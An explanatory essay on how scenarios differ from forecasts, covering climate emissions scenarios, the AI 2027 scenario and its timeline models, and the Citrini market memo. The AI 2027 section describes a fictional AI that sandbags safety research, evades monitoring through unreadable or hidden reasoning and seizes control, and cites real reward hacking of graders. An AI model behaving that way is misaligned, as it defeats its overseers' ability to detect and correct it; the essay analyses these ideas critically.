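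Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on which emissions one counted. RCP4.5 or RCP6.0 fitted the IEA's projections for fossil fuels alone better than RCP8.5 did. They also found that two mid-range scenarios from the newer set that had replaced the RCPs fitted better than SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, even by Schwalm's method. In *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) insisted on using total emissions, which include those from clearing land, and the original four pathways.

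Both comparisons can be correct. Suppose a scenario has 36 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels and 4 billion from land clearing, while the real figures are 34 and 6. Both total 40 billion. The atmosphere responds to the total, so Schwalm's group chose a sensible measure for warming so far. But RCP8.5 gets its later growth from fossil fuels, and faster forest clearing than the scenario assumed isn't evidence that the world will burn far more coal in 2090. A match up to 2020 also can't settle what happens afterwards. Emissions could follow RCP8.5 exactly until 2050 and then fall to zero, and RCP8.5 would still have been the best match in every check before 2050.

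Hausfather and Peters had the stronger case about 2100, while Schwalm's group defended RCP8.5 as a tool for measuring physical risk, especially up to mid-century, and wrote that "if RCP8.5 did not exist, we'd have to create it". Hausfather and Peters also accepted it as a way to explore extreme outcomes, provided that authors labelled it an unlikely worst case.

### Whether scenarios should carry odds

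Climate scientists had argued before about rough probabilities like "unlikely". In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios without ranking them by likelihood. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in Nature the following year. He argued that people who have to decide how much to spend on protection need probabilities, and will make up their own if experts don't provide any.

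Climate researchers commonly use seven of the newer scenarios, including SSP5-8.5. A user who knows nothing else might give each an equal chance, which would make SSP5-8.5 about 14% likely. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, a 2024 paper, compared the seven with a set of projections that have probabilities attached, and put the chance that emissions in 2100 would exceed those in SSP5-8.5 at well below 1%. The user's guess also depends on how many scenarios the modellers published, since adding seven more would halve it.

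Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had both worked on the IPCC's scenarios, replied to Schneider in 2001. Nakićenović later helped write the paper that defined RCP8.5. They argued that scientists can estimate the odds of a natural event from repeated measurements, but nobody can repeat a century of politics, invention and family life. Future emissions depend on choices people haven't made yet, so any odds given to a scenario would be expert opinion presented as measurement.

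Another reason for caution is that the odds of an emissions path are little use to somebody who is choosing the path. A world government deciding whether to tax carbon would want to know what follows with the tax and what follows without it. Each policy is an imposed condition, so the chance that the government adopts it is irrelevant. But no such government exists. A port authority planning a sea wall has almost no influence on global emissions, and even a large country controls only part of them, so both have to predict what others will emit. If experts give the port authority no odds, it still has to choose a height for the wall, and that choice implies some odds. Schneider's argument therefore seems stronger for most people who use scenarios.

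The climate dispute resumed in 2020, when Hausfather and Peters proposed assigning probabilities to emissions scenarios. Reactor engineers had made a similar choice, with mixed results, when they moved from assumed releases to event trees. Critics replied to Hausfather and Peters that a single set of best estimates could give decision-makers false certainty and leave them with costly adjustments if events turned out differently. This is a good argument against publishing a single set, but a much weaker one against publishing several estimates that disagree.

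### Storylines

In 2018 the climate scientist Theodore Shepherd and colleagues described a *storyline* as a physically consistent account of how a past event unfolded, or of how a plausible future event might unfold. Researchers assign no probability to a storyline in advance. They try to understand what drives the event and whether those drivers are plausible.

Suppose a storm stalls over a valley and floods a town. Whether such storms will become more common depends on wind patterns, and climate models may differ on those. If half the models show the storms moving north and half show them moving south, the average shows little change, although none of the models predicts that. The effect of temperature on moisture is much better understood. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so an analyst can take the same storm, assume the air is 2 °C warmer, and estimate,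 as a reasonable first guess, that about 14% more rain would fall. The town can then check whether its drains and its dam would cope.

The storyline separates the well-understood physics of moist air from the poorly understood future path of storms. It also starts from an event that people in the town remember. But like any if-then scenario, it doesn't estimate how often to expect the storm, which the town needs to know before paying for a bigger dam. The analyst also chooses which storm to study, and a careless reader can mistake a vivid storyline for a forecast as easily as they can a global emissions pathway.

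### The executive order and the new scenarios

In May 2025 the dispute reached American federal policy through a White House executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. The order calls RCP8.5 a worst case with "highly unlikely assumptions", such as coal use by 2100 that exceeds estimates of recoverable coal. It also cites scientists' warnings against presenting the scenario as likely.

According to PolicyRisk's *President Orders Science Back to the Gold Standard Era*, the order requires agencies to be open about how likely their assumptions are, and to rely on highly unlikely ones only if the law requires it or the assumptions are otherwise pertinent to the decision. Hausfather and Peters would have little reason to object to the first rule. The second is riskier, because regulators have good reason to study some highly unlikely events, such as a failed reactor containment. The exception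 for pertinent assumptions leaves room for such work, but officials who dislike a result could decide that its assumptions weren't pertinent. The point about coal counts against the route to RCP8.5 more than against studies of what its greenhouse gas concentrations would do.

Scientists were already preparing a replacement. Every few years, as Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, explains, climate modelling groups run a coordinated set of simulations of the future. The plan for the next round appeared in April 2026. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, write that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", given the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. They propose seven scenarios:

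| Scenario | What it assumes or aims for |
|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy, and emissions are as high as plausible |
| High-to-Low | Emissions stay high until the second half of the century, then fall to net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 |
| Medium-to-Low | Emissions follow Medium until 2040, then decline to net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 |
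| Low | Warming probably stays below 2 °C |
| Very Low | Warming passes 1.5 °C by as little as plausible and returns to it by 2100 |
| Low-to-Negative | Cuts start later than in Very Low, and removing greenhouse gases brings warming back to 1.5 °C by 2100 |

For the scenarios in the last three rows, the designers chose a temperature first and then looked for emissions that would produce it. The condition therefore already includes the consequence, and finding that the Low scenario stays below 2 °C would not be a discovery. The full climate models could still give a different result.

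Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) reported that Donald Trump wrote "good riddance" to RCP8.5 on social media in May. RealClimate dismissed the fuss because each round of simulations gets new scenarios and scientists had planned this update for years. Older scenarios also go out of date because they have to join up with what has already happened. The new set starts from emissions in 2023, the previous one from 2014.

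That explains why there is a new set, but not why the top of the range came down. Pielke disputes that climate policy or cheap renewables made the old scenario implausible. If he is right, researchers spent years studying a future that was never likely, rather than one the world avoided by heeding a fair warning. Guided Civic Revival's *How different are RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 climate change impacts?* accepts the scenario's retirement as normal scientific updating, but says that it took too long and that crediting mainly climate policy misrepresents what happened. Van Vuuren's team itself cites a 2017 critique of the scenario's plausibility, which gives some support to the complaint about timing.

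Pielke goes too far, though, when he says the old scenarios describe "impossible futures". Van Vuuren and colleagues call a scenario plausible if its likelihood isn't negligible, so an implausible one is very unlikely rather than impossible. They also call plausibility a subjective judgement and accept that the future might fall outside their range. Pielke calls research that used the old scenarios "a foundation of sand". That is a fair criticism of a paper that treated RCP8.5 as the expected future and measured the benefit of policy against it. It doesn't apply to a paper that estimated how much ice would melt at a given concentration of carbon dioxide, because that estimate doesn't depend on how likely the concentration is.

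The new scenarios still have no probabilities attached. Van Vuuren's team says that the methods for producing them involve judgements that researchers don't widely share. The team does expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between, which gives users a rough ranking. The plausibility judgements are also conditional, because every scenario assumes that climate change does no damage to the economy or society that produces the emissions. Impact researchers are supposed to add the damage later. The assumption matters most in the High scenario, where the damage would be greatest.

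Lower emissions in the highest scenario don't rule out extreme warming. Preliminary estimates of warming in 2100 run from about 1.5 °C to almost 3.5 °C, but *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the IAMC, the scenario modellers' association, says warming could still exceed 4 °C if the climate responds more strongly than expected. Most of the new simulations will also start from emissions instead of concentrations. Each model will then calculate how much carbon dioxide stays in the air, so the same scenario can produce a wider range of results.

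The Medium scenario is now the obvious one to call "business as usual". It is much closer to current trends than RCP8.5 was, but it assumes that governments keep their 2025 policies unchanged for 75 years.

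## AI 2027, a scenario written by forecasters

Climate modellers published their scenarios without odds, and readers supplied their own. In April 2025 a team of forecasters published AI 2027, a scenario about AI, along with estimates of when its main events might happen, but many readers still got the odds wrong.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might overtake people by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI the year before because he thought it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). His co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it more fun to read. Their nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

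### The story and its two endings

The story covers 2025 and 2026 in steps of a few months, then slows to one month at a time. It follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses each AI model to help build the next. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. China steals it in February. In March OpenBrain has Agent-3, a *superhuman coder*, which means it can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. By September 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are making a year's worth of progress in AI algorithms every week, and there are signs that they are working against the company. A whistleblower goes to the New York Times in October, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

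The story splits here into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and AIs gradually take control of the economy and political institutions. In mid-2030, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. The Existential Risk Observatory criticised RAND for neglecting this sequence, in which AIs take control before they cause extinction. In the "slowdown" ending, humans remain in control.

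The difference between the two endings of AI 2027 isn't an estimate of what the committee would achieve by slowing down, because the forecasters wrote the endings in different ways. They wrote the race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They then wrote the slowdown ending, which they found harder, by looking for the most likely route to an outcome in which humans keep control. Its outcome was therefore fixed in advance, as in the climate scenarios that start from a temperature target.

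### A best guess in the form of a story

In its website version, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* calls its scenario "our best guess" and states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." In the PDF's foreword, it acknowledges that "much of this is guesswork".

AI 2027 falls between a stipulation and a forecast. The Federal Reserve assumes a deep recession to test banks, whether or not it expects one, while Kokotajlo's team picked events because it found them likely. But most of the events have no stated probability, and some were included because the story had to have something specific at that point. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is worth working out specific ones, even if any particular one is unlikely.

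AI 2027 presents its later forecasts with less confidence. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends existing trends. Its speed of progress in 2027 is roughly the forecasters' median guess, but they think progress could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. They compare forecasting from October 2027 onward to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

AI 2027 is a chain of best guesses, each of which assumes the earlier ones came true. By the time the committee meets, the claim is roughly "if all this has happened, this is what we'd expect next", which could be right even if the events leading up to it are unlikely.

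### The story's date, the authors' medians and the odds of the whole story

The story's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), one of the research supplements published with the story, gives later *median* forecasts, the years by which forecasters thought a superhuman coder had a 50% chance of existing. Lifland's own median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. Lifland's 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

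AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. When AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

Kokotajlo and colleagues set their best guess somewhat earlier than their own medians. A footnote explains that the story depicts "something like our mode". The *mode* is the single most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 16% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 8% in 2029 and 7% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, even though the forecaster thinks there is an 84% chance that AGI will arrive in some other year. The median is 2030, when the running total passes 50%.

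The probability that the whole story comes true is lower still, because adding details can't raise it. The introduction doesn't give a figure. Lifland recalls perhaps 10–20% for the specific goals the story's AIs end up with. If we treat the year and the goals as independent and multiply the invented 16% for the year by 15% for the goals, we get 2.4%, before accounting for the Chinese theft or the whistleblower. The danger could still be large, since an AI could also escape human control in 2031 with different goals and no whistleblower.

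The title gives only the mode, the forecasters' single most likely year. That year was closer to a median when the team began its first draft, because Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027, but he moved it to 2028 two months before publication. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Inc. later ran a headline saying that an expert had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", which is wrong even as a summary of the story, in which humanity lasts until 2030. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median.

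Confusing the mode with the median also exaggerated how much the authors had changed their minds. Several newspapers compared the authors' new medians with their old mode, 2027. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030. Counted from the middle of 2027, following the convention in the authors' own records, that looks like a delay of almost three and a half years, but his median had moved by about two and a half.

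### The curve behind the date

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler model starts from METR's *time horizon*, which measures AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. In early 2025 the best AI model could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. The forecasters estimated how long the horizon must be for an AI to count as a superhuman coder, and how quickly the horizon doubles. Their median doubling time was 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that doublings would keep that pace and a 45% chance that they would speed up, each taking 10% less time than the last.

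The strongest published criticism of the model is about the second option. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. Counting from March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2028. The table shows the effect from the same start date, assuming 2,000 working hours per year and leaving out the model's other adjustments.

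| Time horizon needed | Doublings needed | Date at a steady 4.5 months | Date if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 10 | Late 2028 | Summer 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 16 | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |
| A million years | 33 | Summer 2037 | Autumn 2028 |

On the accelerating curve, it makes little difference to the forecast whether a superhuman coder must handle ten-year or million-year tasks. The forecast depends largely on the curve's shape, and the evidence for that shape was thin. Horizons had doubled every 7 months since 2019 and every 3.5 months in the latest data, but the latest data had few points. The forecasters also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

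The authors accepted much of the criticism. They dropped one of their arguments for acceleration and admitted that a graph they had shared didn't show a typical run of their model. In July 2025 they announced corrections that made the median date a year and a half later. They later found a bug in their second model, which estimated the gaps between a research benchmark and real work. The bug had made that model's date about nine months too early.

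Lifland's personal forecast held up better than the models did. He had predicted that a superhuman coder would arrive in 2030, later than either model's median, partly because he thought the models might be flawed. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

A later objection, in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws on data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their companies. Naam finds that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and that the length of the real tasks OpenAI's models can do with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* projected. He had little comparable data from Anthropic.

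By then the authors had reduced their reliance on time horizons. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses" and added two other methods, one based on company revenue and one on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2x and the part above 1x was doubling every five months. He expected full automation of coding at about 20x. For the part above 1x to grow from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would be spring 2028.

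The new method deals with Naam's objection in principle, because uplift is about real work. But the measurements are poor. Kokotajlo relied partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who he suspects overestimate uplift, and he treated the 1.04x from a METR study as roughly a lower limit. Starting from 1.04x would take nearly nine doublings and delay the date to 2030. The authors were encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates, but they concede that they may have unconsciously picked inputs that fitted their existing beliefs.

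### How the authors graded 2025

In early 2026 the authors compared the story's first year with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measurable prediction a speed, where 1 means events moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, events had moved at about 65% of the story's pace. Most predictions without numbers were on schedule.

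Individual results varied a lot. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than the leading companies' valuations did in the scenario. Progress on time horizons was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the model but only 66% as fast as on the faulty graph, so the score depends on which one counts as the prediction.

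The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead. The August 2026 update raised the estimate to roughly 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% to work out his own forecast.

The forecasters convert the pace of events into a date by stretching the scenario's timeline. AI 2027 takes 21 months to get from publication to the start of 2027, when AI research begins its runaway acceleration. At 65% of the pace, that takes 32 months and ends in late 2027. The forecasters expect growth in computing power to slow, so they moved this to mid-2028. The calculation assumes that events will follow the scenario and estimates only their speed, and the forecasters use it only while events seem roughly on track. By August 2026,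 events had departed from the chapter "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government merges its AI companies' research in mid-2026. The forecasters saw no sign that this had happened.

Their forecasts for AGI moved in the meantime, although the story stayed as it was:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
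| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The forecasts then shifted back towards earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an *automated coder* moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. This milestone, slightly weaker than the superhuman coder, is reached when a company would rather lay off its human programmers than give up AI for coding. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts at that point, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030.

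The August update also changed what the medians mean. They now forecast when a milestone will arrive if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The earlier documents implied that the medians allowed for political or voluntary slowdowns, but the forecasters admit that they hadn't thought much about this and that some of them had assumed no slowdown. So some of the older medians were closer to overall forecasts and others to conditional ones. The distinction has some practical importance, since OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra that month.

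Forecasts of dated trends can be graded this way because a benchmark score or revenue figure can be checked against its predicted date. Even perfect marks for 2025 wouldn't test what would follow if an AI like Agent-4 turned against its makers, since nobody has yet built one. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* makes a similar point, that "aligned" is so far "a claim, not a measurement". Researchers can still gather indirect evidence by examining how today's models behave when training rewards dishonesty.

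### Does the story argue for its safeguard failure?

Oversight of Agent-4 is the safeguard that fails in September 2027. Agent-4 works too fast for people to check, so Agent-3 tests and monitors it. The scenario depends on two failures: training gives Agent-4 goals that OpenBrain didn't intend, and the monitoring doesn't establish this clearly enough for anyone to act.

AI 2027 argues that training would go wrong. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mainly to succeed at hard tasks, with a small share of training for honesty. Where answers can't be checked, the scoring doesn't distinguish honest claims from those that only look honest, so training rewards both equally. AI 2027 cites real cases, including an OpenAI training run in which models cheated the grading system and revealed it by writing "let's hack" in their reasoning. These cases are decent evidence that such training can produce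 a dishonest model.

AI 2027 is much weaker evidence for a hostile AI. Agent-3 and Agent-4 go through similar training, but Agent-3 ends up merely trying to look good, while Agent-4 plots to build a successor loyal to itself. AI 2027 explains how longer and more intense training might cause this, but it also says that there is no consensus on what goals such systems would develop, and that it describes one specific hypothesis to be concrete. The hostility is therefore mostly an assumption, with a plausible account of how it might arise. Lifland's 10–20% applies only to the particular goals in the story, and other goals could also lead to hostility.

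The monitoring fails partly because nobody can read Agent-4's reasoning. Today's models reason largely in written text, but in the story OpenBrain lets its models pass long strings of numbers to themselves instead, which AI 2027 calls *neuralese*. By the test applied to RAND's study, this is a built-in mechanism. AI 2027 acknowledges that if AIs still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". It suggests substitutes, such as models learning to hide messages in harmless-looking English, but doesn't follow those versions through.

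Even so, monitoring turns up evidence against Agent-4. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety research, as if it had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity also pick up thoughts of deception and takeover. Agent-4 never tries to leave its datacentre, because people keep giving it more responsibility as long as it seems trustworthy. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents was a different kind of failure, and it doesn't show whether a system would hide its aims this patiently.

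So the final safeguard is the committee, which has worrying but inconclusive evidence and a Chinese rival two months behind. That gap is also an assumption. It depends on the theft and on the merger of Chinese research, which hadn't happened on schedule. The August 2026 update put the real gap at about seven months, which would give a committee more time to investigate. But in their first grading of the scenario, the forecasters found that the leading American companies were at most two months apart, whereas the scenario had OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of the others. The pressure to keep going could therefore come from another American company.

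## The Citrini memo and why readers take scenarios for predictions

*AI 2027* presents its story as a best guess, so readers who took it for a forecast were at least partly right. In February 2026 the investment firm Citrini Research published an AI story called *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Its second paragraph begins, "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." The story came out on a Sunday. American share prices fell the next day, and shares in several companies mentioned in the story fell much further than the market.

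### What the memo assumed

After a short preface, the piece is written as a memo to investors dated June 30, 2028. In it, American unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is down 38% from its peak in October 2026. The rest of the memo recounts how this happened.

Citrini states the condition in the preface, where it asks what would follow if its optimism about AI turned out to be right. In the story, AI agents become good enough to replace many office workers. Companies lay people off and spend part of the savings on more AI, which lets them lay off more. The former office workers spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and cut their own costs the same way. People also let AI agents do their shopping, which ruins businesses that depend on customers' habits, such as delivery apps and credit card companies. The losses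 then spread to finance. In 2027, software companies default on loans in which life insurers had invested ordinary households' savings, and by June 2028 lenders are worrying about the mortgages of well-paid professionals.

Citrini calls this a loop with "no natural brake". By the test applied to RAND's study, that is a built-in mechanism, as the memo's own figures show. In one example, a company that spent $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million, which saves it $15 million. If the company uses the savings to cut its prices, customers can afford more, and if it pays its shareholders, they will spend some of the money. Either would slow the loop, though perhaps not by much, since rich shareholders tend to save a lot of what they receive. Citrini also assumes that AI creates few new jobs for people and that the government responds too slowly.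 A reader could expect AI to keep improving and still doubt any of these assumptions.

A story can be unlikely even when each of its steps is more likely than not. Suppose this one depends on five things: AI improves fast enough, companies cut staff instead of expanding, the people they lay off can't find comparable work, the losses spread through the insurers, and the government fails to act in time. If each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain has about a 17% chance.

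The disclaimer also covers less than it seems to. At the end, Citrini reminds readers that it is still February 2026 and that the loops haven't begun. Citrini is certain that some of the events won't happen, but also makes a forecast, calling it "equally certain that machine intelligence will continue to accelerate". If a writer says AI will certainly keep improving and then describes a crash caused by its success, it is understandable for readers to conclude that the writer expects a crash. The inference fails only because the scenario requires much more than continued progress, including AI agents that by 2028 are smarter than almost everyone at almost everything.

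### The sell-off of February 23

The S&P 500 fell 1% that Monday and the Nasdaq fell 1.1%, according to Meduza's *Доклад исследовательской группы Citrini Research привел к падению фондовых индексов в США* (2026), a Russian-language report that relays the Wall Street Journal's account. The Dow, which tracks only 30 companies, including IBM and American Express, lost 1.7%. The table combines Meduza's figures for individual companies with those in The Daily Upside's *Hypothetical AI Doomsday Scenario Lights Up Wall Street’s HALO Trade* (2026).

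| Company | Fall on February 23 | Does the memo name it? |
|---|---|---|
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Yes, as the "poster child" for businesses that AI shopping agents destroy |
| American Express | 7.2% | Yes, as the card company hit hardest |
| Visa and Mastercard | 4% or more | Yes |
| Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler | More than 9% | No |
| IBM | 13% | No |

Meduza lists IBM and the three software companies among those Citrini mentioned, but none of the four appears in the memo. So the biggest falls in the table were in companies Citrini hadn't named. IBM had its worst day in 25 years, which The Daily Upside attributes instead to Anthropic's announcement that its Claude Code tool could modernise a programming language that runs on IBM's computers. The Wall Street Journal also blamed renewed uncertainty about White House trade policy for part of the fall in the indexes.

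The falls in DoorDash's and the card companies' shares are the best evidence that the memo moved prices. Anthropic's announcement had no obvious bearing on food delivery, and worries about trade policy should have hurt most companies, but DoorDash fell more than six times as far as the S&P 500. Citrini had also given investors specific reasons to sell. It argued that AI agents will send each order through the cheapest service rather than a favourite app, and will avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments. In the memo's scenario, Mastercard's shares drop 9% the day after it reports the first signs of this, in April 2027. Its real shares fell before there was any such report.

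The memo's effect on software companies is harder to judge. It describes a collapse in software prices, which could have frightened investors into selling shares in companies it didn't mention. But investors were already nervous. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) counts several waves of AI-related selling over the previous year or so, and says only that this dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

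In FXStreet's *The Citrini report*, the analyst Pablo Piovano argues that the sell-off had more to do with investors' positions than with AI. He says so many of them had bet on the AI boom that any credible alternative story could make them take their profits. This is plausible, although one could say it after almost any fall in a popular investment, and the memo and investors' positions could both have contributed. On this evidence, the memo probably caused a good part of the falls in DoorDash and the card companies and little of IBM's. Nobody can say how much of the 1% fall in the S&P 500 it caused.

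### Did investors think it was a prediction?

The fall in prices doesn't show that investors took the memo for a prediction. Suppose they believe that the S&P 500 would be worth 38% less if Citrini's scenario came true. Raising the scenario's probability by about 2.6 percentage points, say from 2% to 4.6%, should then lead them to value the index 1% lower. If DoorDash would lose 80% of its value in the scenario, a rise of about 8 points would account for a 6.6% fall in its price. An investor who had never thought about AI shopping agents could reasonably raise their estimate by that much after reading the memo, while knowing that it was a scenario.

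Most of the coverage also correctly called the memo a scenario. The Daily Upside wrote that Citrini "imagines a scenario (it doesn't predict one)". Mistakes appeared mainly in headlines and rebuttals. Zonebourse's *La prophétie de Citrini Research ébranle Wall Street* (2026) calls the memo a prophecy in the headline but states in the first sentence that it isn't a forecast. Alap Shah, who had supplied the idea for the memo, told reporters that he had expected only a small reaction. According to Meduza, he added that AI's effects on office jobs would probably show up soonest in the United States, because American companies can fire people easily. He may be right, but readers could reasonably take that as a prediction.

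Within days Citadel Securities, one of the largest American trading firms, published a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight. Fortune (2026), which called the memo "financial fiction", reported that Flight had debunked it using up-to-date economic data. But data from February 2026 can't refute a story about 2028 whose authors agree that the trouble hasn't started. Such data help to show how likely the crisis is, which investors need to know and Citrini left out. They reveal much less about what would happen if AI did replace millions of office workers. A critic of that part of the memo has to challenge the mechanism it describes. Daly, in *The Convergence Problem*, mentions that Mike Konczal did this by putting the objections about who gets the gains from AI into formal economic models.

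Daly also records that the economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles' *War of the Worlds*, the 1938 radio play that presented a Martian invasion as a series of news bulletins. The format is similar, since Citrini's memo contains invented, dated headlines credited to Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times. But nobody reading it in February 2026 could have thought that unemployment was already 10.2%. Readers could only make the subtler mistake of thinking the crisis more likely than the memo gave them reason to, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s.

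### How a plausible cause raises the estimate

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a test of 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The combination was rated more than three times as likely, although the two events can't both happen unless the suspension does.

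They found a weaker version of the same pattern among 245 Canadian students. Students asked about a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people put its probability at 2.2% on average. Those asked about a California earthquake that caused such a flood put the probability at 3.1%.

The forecasters have a reasonable defence. Each saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. Perhaps those who read about Poland learned of a route to a crisis that the others hadn't thought of, and would have given the bare suspension at least 0.47% if asked. In that case the detail corrected a failure of imagination, which is roughly what Citrini said it wanted to do when it called its scenario "relatively underexplored".

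But this defence doesn't work when the same person gives both estimates. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students to estimate what percentage of the men in a health survey, which covered all ages, had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second group is part of the first, yet 65% of the students gave it the higher figure.

The psychologists asked a new group how common heart attacks are among men over 55, which is a conditional probability. The new group said 59% on average, while the students who had made the error had said 45%, so those students hadn't simply misread the original question as this one. Their answers fit the idea that the conditional probability pulls the other estimate upwards. Readers of an if-then scenario are open to the same error. They think, correctly, that mass layoffs of office workers would very probably hurt the card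 companies, and this makes the whole story, including the layoffs, seem more probable than it should.

The causal link seems to matter a great deal. In a version with a single choice, 58% of students thought a Mr. F. was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made the error when Mr. F.'s heart attack was paired with the age of an unrelated Mr. G. Nearly every event in Citrini's memo has a causal link to the next.

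Some critics of this research suggest that people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", in which case a richer story is the better answer. That may explain some of the errors, but it can't explain all of them, because the health survey asked for percentages and people made similar errors when they bet money on the rolls of a die. But Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to bring the error out, and they warn that their results don't show how common it is in ordinary life.

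### Imagining an outcome on request

None of those questions included a disclaimer. The closest thing to one is in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978). Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked some of his 97 students to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought Carter more likely to win than the others did. Their expectations shifted even though, as Kitzmann and Mistele point out in the textbook chapter *The Availability Heuristic*, the students knew the situation was hypothetical.

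The usual explanation is the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Kitzmann and Mistele illustrate it with committees. Ten people can form 45 different committees of two and 45 of eight, because every choice of two people leaves eight behind. But people think there are more committees of two, apparently because small ones are easier to picture.

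Carroll's other experiment gave a weaker result. He asked 93 students to imagine either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would get into a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of its record for the season showed no such effect. So imagining something doesn't shift every judgement about it. Perhaps people predicting a record think about the actual opponents, so what they imagined influences them less.

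Carroll also asked some students to explain why the imagined event had happened, but this had no additional effect. That seems to conflict with Tversky and Kahneman's finding that the causal link matters. People who imagine an election victory may supply the reasons themselves, so asking for an explanation adds nothing. Or the two kinds of task may work differently.

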